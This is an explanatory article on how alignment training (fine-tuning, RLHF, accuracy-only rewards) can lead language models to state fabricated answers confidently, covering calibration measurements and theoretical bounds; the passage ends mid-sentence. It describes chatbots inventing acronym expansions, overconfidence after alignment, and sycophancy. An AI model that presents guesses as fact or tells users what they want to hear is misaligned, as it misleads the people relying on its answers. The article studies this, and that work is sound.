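# Capability misalignment: why alignment training that rewards definitive answers can induce confident fabrication

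## What capability misalignment means

Capability misalignment is a mismatch between the answers alignment training teaches a language model to give and the knowledge the model has learned. Alignment training is everything developers do to shape a model's responses after it has learned to predict text. When that training requires answers the model has not learned, the model can learn to answer anyway, in the same confident tone it uses for facts it has learned well.

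Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, open with an example of the behaviour. On 11 November 2025 they asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" OpenAI's GPT-5 replied that the letters could mean different things in different contexts and offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it described as a closed-end fund traded in New York. DeepSeek's chatbot began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong. A real expansion, shown in one of the paper's diagrams, is Production Guild of Great Britain.

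None of the three abstained (declined to answer for lack of knowledge). GPT-5's reply contains something like a hedge (wording that marks an answer as uncertain while still giving it), but it concerns the acronym's ambiguity and doesn't indicate that the model might not know any of its meanings. Claude's expansion doesn't match the acronym's letters.

### How developers train a chatbot

Developers start with pretraining, in which they train a model to predict the next word (strictly the next token, a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Most of the model's factual knowledge comes from this stage. The resulting base model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, points out that it may respond with a series of further questions, since people write that way too.

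The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called behaviour cloning. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses, often written by people, and train the model to reproduce the responses. The objective is still next-word prediction, and only the text has changed. The model mainly learns a manner of responding. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* illustrates this with the fragment "The president of the United States in 2006 was". A base model could continue with just a name. The assistant Tülu 3 405B instead returns a complete sentence about George W. Bush and adds the length of his presidency. This habit is harmless as long as the model has learned the facts it adds.

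In preference training, usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes its own responses, and people compare them in pairs and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure checks whether a response is true only to the extent that the people comparing responses do.

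Many newer systems also go through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* lists this stage after instruction tuning and preference tuning. The simplest reward for such tasks, a correctness-only reward, gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer.

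### Knowledge, calibration and fabrication

Every stage after pretraining is limited by the model's knowledge boundary, the line between facts it can reliably recall and facts it cannot. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) traces the boundary to two causes. Some facts occur in the training text too rarely for the model to retain them. In one of the survey's examples, a model attributes the metabolic disease phenylketonuria to a mutation in the haemoglobin gene, when the fault is in a gene called PAH. Other facts are missing from the text because they are too recent or because copyright keeps them out. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since a model may recall the same fact on some attempts and miss it on others.

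A model is well calibrated when the probabilities it gives its answers match how often those answers are right. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds at every other percentage.

A model can be well calibrated and still have very little information. For example, a model with no information about a stranger's birthday is perfectly calibrated if it gives each day of the year a probability of 1 in 365. If it then has to name a day, it will almost certainly be wrong. Abstaining avoids this error but risks over-refusal, where a model declines to answer questions it could have answered correctly.

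A fabrication is a specific false statement that a model presents as fact when it lacks the knowledge. "Hallucination" is a broader term. Huang and colleagues use it for errors including summaries that contradict their source, faulty steps in algebra, and "imitative falsehoods", in which a model repeats a popular error from its training text, such as the belief that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb. A model that repeats the Edison error learned something false, whereas the chatbots seem to have lacked reliable information about PGGB and made up their answers. Huang and colleagues also use "factual fabrication" in a different sense, for claims that nobody can verify against established knowledge, such as an invented history of unicorns in Atlantis.

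### How the term arose and changed

The idea is about two years older than the name. In December 2021 the alignment researcher Leo Gao argued, in the post *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, that a model trained to imitate people will also imitate their confidence, whether or not it shares their knowledge. Such a model would be overconfident when it knows less than the people it imitates and needlessly cautious when it knows more.

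John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought the argument to a wider audience in a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023. According to The Decoder, he argued that fine-tuning a model on correct answers it has not already learned teaches it to make answers up. Goldberg made the argument at greater length in an essay the same month, writing more bluntly that supervised training "teaches the model to lie".

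Huang and colleagues named capability misalignment in the first version of their survey, in November 2023. They divided the ways alignment can cause hallucination into capability misalignment and belief misalignment, and cited Schulman for the former. They said capability misalignment arises when the demands of the alignment data exceed the limits set by pretraining, so that developers in effect train the model to produce content beyond its knowledge. "Capability" is slightly misleading, because what the model lacks is knowledge of particular facts. The definition also covers only the half of Gao's mismatch in which the model knows too little.

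Later surveys loosened the definition. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the term to models aligned with capabilities that their training data does not adequately support, and connects it with invented facts in specialised fields. Two months later, in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) wrote that capability misalignment occurs when alignment training encourages a model to give "definitive answers even when it lacks sufficient knowledge". They credit this claim to Huang and colleagues, who made a different one. Alansari and Luqman add that RLHF may put coherence and confidence ahead of factuality.

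Under the original definition, the fault lies in particular training examples. A developer could remove the cause by finding every demonstration whose answer is outside the model's knowledge and deleting it or replacing the answer with "I don't know". Under the broader definition, there may be no such examples to find. A reward model that gives confident prose higher scores would push towards fabrication even if every question in the training set were well within the model's knowledge.

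The widening also changed the role of reinforcement learning. Schulman proposed it as the remedy. Demonstrations could show a model how to express uncertainty, and reinforcement learning would teach it when to do so. Alansari and Luqman, however, list RLHF among the causes. Schulman had seen the difficulty, and The Decoder's account records the worry that RLHF relies on human approval, on "what's convincing, what sounds right". But the lecture treated this as an obstacle to the remedy, not yet as a second cause of the problem.

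Huang and colleagues dropped the label "capability misalignment" in the revised version of their survey, which sorts these causes by training stage, with one heading for SFT and another for RLHF. They keep their original argument under SFT and add that conventional fine-tuning makes a model complete every response and gives it no way to express uncertainty. Under RLHF they discuss only sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Rewarding a model for sounding confident, which is central to the broader meaning of capability misalignment, doesn't clearly fit under either heading.

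### Belief misalignment

The other category in the original scheme was belief misalignment, a gap between a model's output and its internal information about whether a statement is true. Huang and colleagues start from studies suggesting that a model's internal activations carry this information. The main example of belief misalignment was sycophancy, where typically a model that can answer a question correctly agrees with a user who insists on a wrong answer.

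In a case like that, the model has the correct answer but doesn't give it. In a pure case of capability misalignment, the model has no correct answer to give, and its most accurate output would be that it does not know. The two problems therefore need different remedies. Teaching a model to abstain does little for the sycophantic reply, since the model should have given the answer it had, and teaching it to stand by its answers does nothing for PGGB and might make matters worse.

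The distinction is not perfectly clean, however. Schulman thought that language models can often estimate, at least for simple questions, whether they know the answer. If so, a model may have an internal signal that it doesn't know what PGGB means and still confidently make up a meaning. This looks like belief misalignment because the output departs from the model's internal state, although the "belief" is about the model's own knowledge rather than the meaning of PGGB. Whether a fabricating model has such a signal is an empirical question.

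### What it would mean for alignment to induce fabrication

Under the broader meaning, alignment training can teach a model to fabricate confidently in three ways. The first is imitation, where a model trained on demonstrations containing facts it doesn't have learns to produce plausible answers without knowing the facts. The second is preference, where people or reward models rate confident responses above hesitant ones, and the model learns to sound confident. The third is scoring that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that maximises its score should never abstain. These causes can operate together, but they need different fixes. For example, choosing better demonstrations would not change a scoring rule that rewards guessing.

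The claim that alignment training "induces" fabrication is also ambiguous. It may mean that the training adds fabrications that would not otherwise have occurred, which is how Gao, Schulman and the first version of the survey understood imitation. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) takes a similar view of models that claim they can take actions that they cannot. It argues that training a model to be more helpful, without also specifying what it should do when it cannot help, should produce more such claims. This prediction comes from the paper's interpretation of its results, and it concerns what a model can do more than what it knows, but the proposed mechanism clearly adds fabrications.

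The weaker reading is that fabrication comes from pretraining and alignment training fails to remove it. Kalai and colleagues lean this way. In their account, next-word prediction creates a statistical pressure towards error even when the training text contains no errors. Later stages are meant to correct this, but accuracy-based scoring limits the correction. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work, says that later stages should ideally remove hallucinations, but that this "is not fully successful".

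Critics raised the tension between these readings almost immediately. One reader commented under Goldberg's essay that a figure in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, shows fine-tuned models hallucinating less than base models. The reader asked how SFT could then be causing the problem.

Fine-tuning can reduce fabrication overall even if some of its demonstrations increase it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model fabricates answers to 60 of 100 obscure questions and its fine-tuned successor to 40. Suppose also that the same fine-tuning, without the demonstrations beyond the model's knowledge, would have lowered the figure to 25. Then those demonstrations added 15 fabrications, and the other 25 are ones that fine-tuning failed to remove. Comparing the base model with the fine-tuned one cannot reveal that split, which can only be measured with two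 training runs that differ only in the suspected cause. Even the 60 would be hard to measure, because a base model does not reliably answer questions and its score depends on how the experimenter gets it to answer.

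## Calibration in the base model and after alignment training

A base model's calibration is easier to measure than its rate of fabrication. Researchers can show the model a question with four lettered options, read the probability it assigns to each letter, and repeat the test on the aligned version. They have made this comparison many times since 2022 and have usually found the base model well calibrated and the aligned model overconfident. The implications for fabrication depend on which kind of confidence they measured.

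### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

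Here is the calculation for 100 answers in three bins, with invented numbers.

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 65% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| All answers | 100 | 61 | 61% | | **0.14** |

Most of the error comes from the top bin, where the model is overconfident. The model is underconfident in the bottom bin, which also adds to the total because the formula uses only the size of the gap.

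A low ECE doesn't make a model's confidence informative. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system that guesses randomly on two-way questions, always with 50% confidence, has a perfect ECE. Many researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5, which the random guesser gets, means that confidence carries no information about correctness, and 1 means that it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

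### Four kinds of confidence

The word "confidence" covers at least four different things in this literature, and alignment training need not affect them all in the same way.

Token probability is the probability the network computes for the words of an answer. On a multiple-choice question the answer is a single letter, so this is a single number. Free answers are harder to measure because the same answer can be worded in several ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which mean the same thing but divide the probability among them. One way round this is to show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the word "True", which researchers call P(True).

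Agreement among samples is the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer. The experimenter asks the model one question many times with some randomness, groups the answers by meaning, and counts each group. If 35 of 50 attempts answer "Paris", the confidence in that answer is 70%.

When a prompt asks for a model's confidence as a number, the model generates "80%" as it generates any other text, so the stated percentage is not guaranteed to match its token probabilities. Some experimenters ask for a phrase such as "highly likely" and then convert it into a number.

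The last kind is the tone of the prose. For example, DeepSeek's chatbot introduced its false expansion of PGGB with "Of course!" Tone isn't a number, so ECE doesn't apply to it directly, but it is normally the only one of the four that chatbot users see.

### Early measurements, 2022 and 2023

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) tested base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The largest models were well calibrated as long as the options were labelled with letters, and calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A base model can apparently compare options well and still be poor at rejecting all of them,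 which is closer to what abstention requires.

The researchers also had the models estimate the probability that their own answers were true, called P(True). Answers that the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general, though the probabilities were well calibrated only when the prompt included examples. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but on other kinds of task they were often poor, and mostly too low. So a base model has a good deal of information about what it does and doesn't know, at least for the kind of question on which developers have trained it to report that information.

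Kadavath and colleagues tested an RLHF model only briefly. Its token probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but a single adjustment, raising the temperature to 2.5, largely corrected them on three different evaluations. Temperature is a number that divides the network's raw scores before they become probabilities, and a higher one flattens the distribution. For example, a temperature of 2.5 changes two options at 95% and 5% to about 76% and 24%, without changing their order.

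In that model, RLHF seems to have made confidence levels more extreme while preserving most of the information in them. Adjusting the temperature doesn't correct any answers, because the top-ranked option stays the same. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that this adjustment cannot undo. Later work also suggests that a single temperature is not always enough. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) improved on earlier methods by predicting a separate temperature for each token.

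Two plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect widely known. They show GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, before and after alignment training. The base model's accuracy closely follows its token probabilities, but post-training "hurts calibration significantly", according to the other plot's caption. On exams, the two versions did equally well on average. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids popular misconceptions, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI saw large improvements after RLHF, the same training that hurt calibration. OpenAI had not checked whether TruthfulQA questions had leaked into the RLHF data.

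Tian and colleagues tested the calibration of stated percentages from ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat on trivia, school science and TruthfulQA. Most of these systems did not provide token probabilities, so the researchers compared the percentages with the agreement among ten sampled answers per question. Stated percentages were usually better calibrated. On trivia, GPT-4's ECE was 0.024 by stated percentage and 0.078 by agreement, and ChatGPT's was 0.068 and 0.140. Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, often helped further. But stated percentages were sometimes worse, as with Claude 1 on science questions (0.265 against 0.216). On TruthfulQA, even GPT-4's stated percentages had an ECE of 0.350 when it gave a single guess.

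The experiment compares two kinds of confidence within aligned models and includes no stated percentages from base models. It therefore can't show that alignment training does not harm the calibration of stated confidence, although many people have interpreted the result that way.

### Calibration of meanings

Multiple-choice tests don't show whether a base model is also calibrated when it has to produce an answer itself. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple sampled 50 answers per question, used a program or a second language model to group them by meaning, and compared the most common answer's share of the samples with how often that answer was right. They ran over 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

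Base models were well calibrated in nearly every case where they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, even when they had under a billion parameters. Many of the aligned models were miscalibrated, typically overconfident.

The training objective can explain why base models are calibrated. Suppose a base model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on a group of questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. It could predict its training text better by lowering the probability of that answer on all such questions. Pretraining should make this simple improvement if the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before generating them. Otherwise, calibration should fail. Nakkiran and colleagues confirmed this in base models, which shows that calibration can fail even without alignment training. They used step-by-step reasoning, where a model can't predict its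 final answer until it has worked through the problem. On mathematics problems, the models became *under*confident, since their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples.

By the same argument, SFT should do less damage to calibration than preference training, because it keeps the next-word objective. In one family of models based on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version with SFT alone were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training. SFT may still harm calibration, though, because next-word training calibrates a model to the text it trains on, and demonstrations written by people who know more than the model may be a poor guide to how often the model itself will be right.

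### Base and aligned versions compared in 2026

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and aligned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, measuring several kinds of confidence on the same MMLU questions. The averages over the six models are below, with the aligned models in their normal chat format.

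| Kind of confidence | ECE, base | ECE, aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the option's letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Every kind of calibration got worse after alignment training. The base models' stated confidence was already poorly calibrated, so the claim that base models are well calibrated holds only for the probabilities they assign.

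These figures come from a much harsher test than the one Tian and colleagues used, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. Tian and colleagues asked only about answers the models had chosen themselves. For every measure except the letter probabilities, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models about each of the four options in turn, three of which were wrong. A model that gave 100% confidence to every option would have an ECE of 0.75. The aligned Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.71, so it gave high confidence to almost every option.

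Part of the overconfidence depends on whose answer it appears to be. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answer once as the model's own and once as the user's, the models stated a confidence about 18 percentage points higher for their own. The chat format contributed less than alignment training to the total rise in ECE for letter probabilities, about 0.03 compared with about 0.13.

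Alignment training can make calibration much worse while barely changing accuracy. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma-3-27B's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.04 to 0.48 after alignment training, while its accuracy fell from 49.4% to 47.8%.

Free-form answers to factual questions are more relevant to fabrication than multiple-choice answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of base and aligned models 22,267 questions about trivia and entities of varying fame. They counted the wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. Alignment training increased the number of these answers by a factor of 10 to 35. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 97 to 1,366, or from 0.4% to 6.1% of all questions.

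Some of this increase occurs because more answers, including correct ones, pass the 95% mark. The error rate among those answers, calculated from the paper's counts, is a fairer test. It was about 4% for the base version of Mistral-7B, as expected of a calibrated model, and 25% for the aligned version. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from about 3% to 26%. An application that trusted every answer above 95% would therefore have been wrong about a quarter of the time with these aligned models.

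Huang, Li and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights, because much of it remained when they removed the chat format. Their figures support this less well than they suggest. Removing the format eliminated 47% of the confident errors in Mistral-7B, 59% in Qwen3-8B and 83% in LLaMA-3-8B. Part of this effect may come from their use of average probability. When a chatbot puts a name in a full sentence, the added predictable words can raise the average without making the name any more certain. The paper also gives different counts for the same model in different tables (97 and 63 for the base Mistral-7B), so the multiples are best treated as approximate.

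Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points in all five pairs. The study counts every response as right or wrong, with no category for abstention, so the extra errors may include some replies in which the aligned model declined to answer. The drop is therefore not direct evidence that alignment training adds fabrications.

### Why rewards sharpen probabilities

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) attributes the difference between the training stages to their objectives. A model does best at next-word prediction when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text, whereas reinforcement learning favors whatever output earns the most reward.

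Rewarding correct answers can ruin a model's calibration while reducing the number of false answers it gives. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right 40% of the time, and the model cannot tell which case it is facing. Next-word prediction teaches it to give A with a probability of 60%. If it answers by sampling, it will be right on average 52 times in 100 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A reward for correct answers teaches it to give A every time, which makes it right 60 times in 100, but it now assigns a probability near 100% to an answer that is right 60% of the time.

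To test the explanation, Xie, Liu and Yao further trained an aligned model, Qwen3-4B, in three ways on the same seven tasks. SFT cut its average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and a common form of reinforcement learning made its confidence less reliable. Unlike ordinary SFT data, however, the SFT data here included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct, so the model was practising the skill that the experiment measured. The result shows that SFT can restore calibration, but not that the usual demonstrations preserve it.

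*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that models lose calibration because developers optimise for accuracy and generally don't track calibration, so they don't notice the loss.

### What survives alignment training

An aligned model's confidence can be much too high and still be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Xie, Liu and Yao found this in five open aligned models before any further training. Average ECE was poor, ranging from 0.11 to 0.26, but average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.81. On trivia, they asked each model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.83, so when asked, it could distinguish many of its fabrications from its correct answers, even though it had presented both as answers. This fits the earlier finding that a single change of temperature could repair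 an RLHF model's calibration.

The evidence on agreement among samples is mixed. Huang, Li and colleagues took questions that aligned models had answered confidently but wrongly and asked each one ten more times. In 68% of cases, the models kept giving the same false name. A measure based on how much the sampled answers differ in meaning had an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but 0.51 in aligned ones, barely better than chance.

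Larger commercial models seem to do better. Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each of 4,326 hard factual questions twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Calculated from their scores, wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while correct answers fell only from 49% to 42%. Disagreement between answers must still have been a good sign of error in GPT-5, since the procedure removed a much larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones.

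None of these studies measures tone. A model whose probabilities still distinguish what it knows from what it is guessing may state both in the same confident tone, and a base model can do this too.

### Why a calibrated model fabricates

A model with no information about a stranger's birthday can be perfectly calibrated by giving each date a probability of 1 in 365. But a date sampled from that model will be wrong, on average, 364 times in 365.

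The model's ignorance is easy to see in its probabilities and in repeated samples, since 50 attempts at the same birthday would produce about 47 different dates. It can't be seen in a single answer, because biographies and obituaries tend to state birthdays without hedging, and a model that imitates them writes "born on 14 March" whether the date has a probability of 99% or 0.3%. Calibration governs how often the model produces each date and doesn't require it to add a hedge.

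Pretraining does little to teach a model to write "I don't know" instead of a birthday, because people who mention a birthday in the training text usually know it.

### A lower bound on errors

Kalai and colleagues turned this idea into a general theorem about base models. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, and compare two tasks. The first is generating text, where the error rate is the probability that the model produces something in E. The second is judging whether a given text is valid. Half of the texts to be judged come from the training distribution, which they assume contains no errors, and half are drawn uniformly at random from E. The language model serves as the judge, and a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.

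Their Theorem 1 states that

generative error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudging validity) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model produces texts above the probability threshold and how often such texts occur in the training distribution.

The proof covers the two mistakes a judge can make. If the judge accepts an error, the model must have given that text a probability above 1/|E|. The text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the judging task, so it adds at least twice as much to the generative error rate as to the misjudging rate. If the judge rejects valid texts, those texts lie below the threshold, and a model with a small δ produces texts below the threshold about as often as they occur in training. Valid texts account for very little of that output, at most |V|/|E|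 of the model's total output, so the rest must be errors. The factor of two applies here as well because training texts make up only half of the judging task.

The bound is nearly exact for the birthday model. For one stranger, there is one valid date and 364 errors. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. It classifies the errors correctly but also rejects the true date, which gives a misjudging rate of one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, just below the actual rate of 364/365.

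The theorem holds for any language model, but it is useful only when errors greatly outnumber valid texts and δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because otherwise the model could improve its predictions just by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together. This requires a model flexible enough to make that adjustment and training good enough to find it. Requiring a small δ is a weak condition, because δ concerns a single threshold, while ECE covers the whole range of confidence. Even a model that gives every text the same probability satisfies it. A version of the theorem for questions and answers also assumes that the questions in training and in use come from the same distribution. This assumption is unrealistic, as is the assumption that training text contains no errors, but Kalai and colleagues expect real models to make more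 errors when these assumptions fail.

### Facts that appear once

Theorem 3 applies this to facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, where knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help predict someone's own. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from the possible ones and written only one way, and that "I don't know" is also a valid response. The key quantity is the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in training divided by the total number of training examples. If Einstein's birthday appears 80 times and 20 other people's birthdays appear once each, the singleton rate is 20/100, or 20%.

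With a probability of at least 99%, a model trained on N examples satisfies

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should therefore fabricate at least about 20% of the time. The correction terms matter for small training sets. For birthdays and a billion examples the bound is about 19%, less any miscalibration, while for a million examples it is only about 8%.

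The facts a model has seen help predict its errors, even though it could have memorised them, because they are evidence about the facts it hasn't seen. Alan Turing devised a method that uses the share of observations so far that have occurred only once to estimate how likely the next observation is to be new. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all, and a calibrated model will guess at those.

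The bound is nearly the best possible in this setting, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate. Real models can do much worse. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times online, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network may store such details badly. The capitals of countries also all appear repeatedly, but models rarely get them wrong.

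### Abstention and the loss of calibration

Theorem 1 also implies that if a model can't tell valid statements from errors, yet makes no errors, its δ must be large. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, consider the extreme case of a model that answers everything with "I don't know". It never states a falsehood, but if that sentence makes up 1% of the training distribution and 100% of the model's output, δ is 0.99. They contrast it with a model that picks at random from all the valid statements, which makes no errors and has a δ of zero. Such a model would have to know which statements are valid, and it has no way to find this out for birthdays missing from its training text.

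A model that abstains when it lacks knowledge therefore cannot keep the base model's calibration in this sense. Kalai and colleagues accept this, writing that aligned models should not hallucinate "and hence should be poorly calibrated". So a loss of calibration alone does not prove harm, because successfully training a model to abstain would also cause it.

This defence is more limited than it may appear, because δ and ECE measure different things. A model can abstain more often without being overconfident when it does answer. For example, a model could abstain on every stranger's birthday and answer only about famous people, with 95% confidence and 95% accuracy. Its δ may be very large, because it writes "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text, but the ECE of the answers it gives is zero.

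OpenAI's preprint reprints the GPT-4 plots alongside this argument, but those plots and the 2026 MMLU results both come from questions where the model chooses among four letters and can't abstain. Abstention therefore can't explain why those models became overconfident, and the theorem gives no reason to regard the change as a benefit. The plots also don't show that GPT-4 fabricated more after alignment training, since a model can become overconfident while giving fewer false answers, as the 60–40 example shows. Finding out whether it did would require counting false answers and abstentions from both versions on the same questions.

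## Fine-tuning on answers the model does not know

SFT is still next-word prediction, so it has the same problem that makes a base model write "born on 14 March" about a stranger. Demonstration writers usually know the answers they give, but the model may not.

### Imitating someone who knows more

Gao's argument concerns a piece of information, h, that the demonstrator has and the model lacks. If x is what the demonstrator writes, the model's best prediction of x is

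P(x) = sum over h of P(x|h) × P(h)

Here P(h) is the probability the model assigns to each possible value h of the missing information, and P(x|h) is the probability that the demonstrator would write x if h were the true value. A perfect imitator produces each x with probability P(x), which gives the same distribution of outputs as drawing a value of h at random from P(h) and then writing what a demonstrator who had observed that value would write. Imitation therefore amounts to guessing the missing fact and then writing as confidently as someone who has checked it.

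Suppose a model gives the three possible answers to a question probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and it imitates demonstrators who always know the answer and state it flatly. The model also states an answer flatly every time, because its demonstrators never abstain, and it is wrong in 62% of cases. If the demonstrators did not know one answer in ten and said so, the model would abstain about one time in ten, and what the demonstrators did not know would determine when. Gao's example was that a model would ask clarifying questions only as often as the better-informed people it imitates.

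Nothing in the output marks the error as a guess. Developers could put everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt, but Gao considered this impractical because people leave so much unstated.

Conversely, a model that knows more than its demonstrators will request information it doesn't need and then make the decision a less informed person would have made. Gao thought this less dangerous, although it wastes resources and can make a model look less knowledgeable than it is. The same model can err in both directions on different subjects. Differences in ability can cause the same problem. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrators will use a calculator too rarely, and one that is better will use it too often.

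Gao also applied the argument to GPT-2 and GPT-3, because predicting the next word is a form of imitating the people who wrote the text. On its own, Gao's version explains why SFT would fail to remove a base model's existing tendency to fabricate, while Schulman's gives a reason to expect SFT to make that tendency worse.

### Training a model to answer anyway

In his 2023 lecture, as reported by The Decoder, Schulman described a pretrained model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that reads answers off the graph. A demonstration might pair a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "Sci-Fi". The graph already contains that fact, so the model learns to output stored facts. Another demonstration might pair a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If the graph lacks that film, the model learns to produce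 an answer even when it has no stored fact to draw on.

The second demonstration is true, so fact-checking the training data would not catch the problem. Whether a demonstration causes it depends on what the particular model knows, which the people who write demonstrations usually can't see. Schulman added that training on incorrect answers can also cause the reverse error, teaching a model to withhold information.

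The problem also arises when developers train one model on another's answers, as they did with Alpaca, an early open imitation of OpenAI's chatbots. Schulman predicted that this would teach a smaller model with fewer facts to hallucinate more often. Goldberg pointed out that the smaller model might also learn to abstain on questions it could have answered, because the larger model had abstained on them.

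Goldberg described two possible outcomes when a demonstration goes beyond the model's knowledge. The model might memorise that one question and answer, which he thought harmless but not very useful, since developers want it to handle new questions. Or it might generalise and learn to make things up. Readers of the essay objected that Schulman's picture assumes light fine-tuning that leaves the knowledge graph unchanged. They argued that if developers update all the weights, the model can learn that the film is called "Solo", as it would have in pretraining.

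### Sorting facts into known and unknown

To test the argument, researchers first need to find out which facts a model knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this with a procedure called SLiCK. They asked the base model PaLM 2-S a question about each fact, using ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's top answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They then used the resulting 170 answers to sort each fact into one of four categories.

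| Category | Rule | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Top answer always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Top answer sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Top answer never right, but a sampled answer sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
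| Unknown | No attempt right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

They then fine-tuned copies of the model on 6,142 questions with correct answers, varying the share of Unknown facts. They updated all the weights and trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data), long enough for the model to memorise every answer. The test questions were about different people, places and works.

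The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. At that point, removing the Unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference. By the end of training they had become very harmful. A simple linear formula fits the results well, with accuracy in percent:

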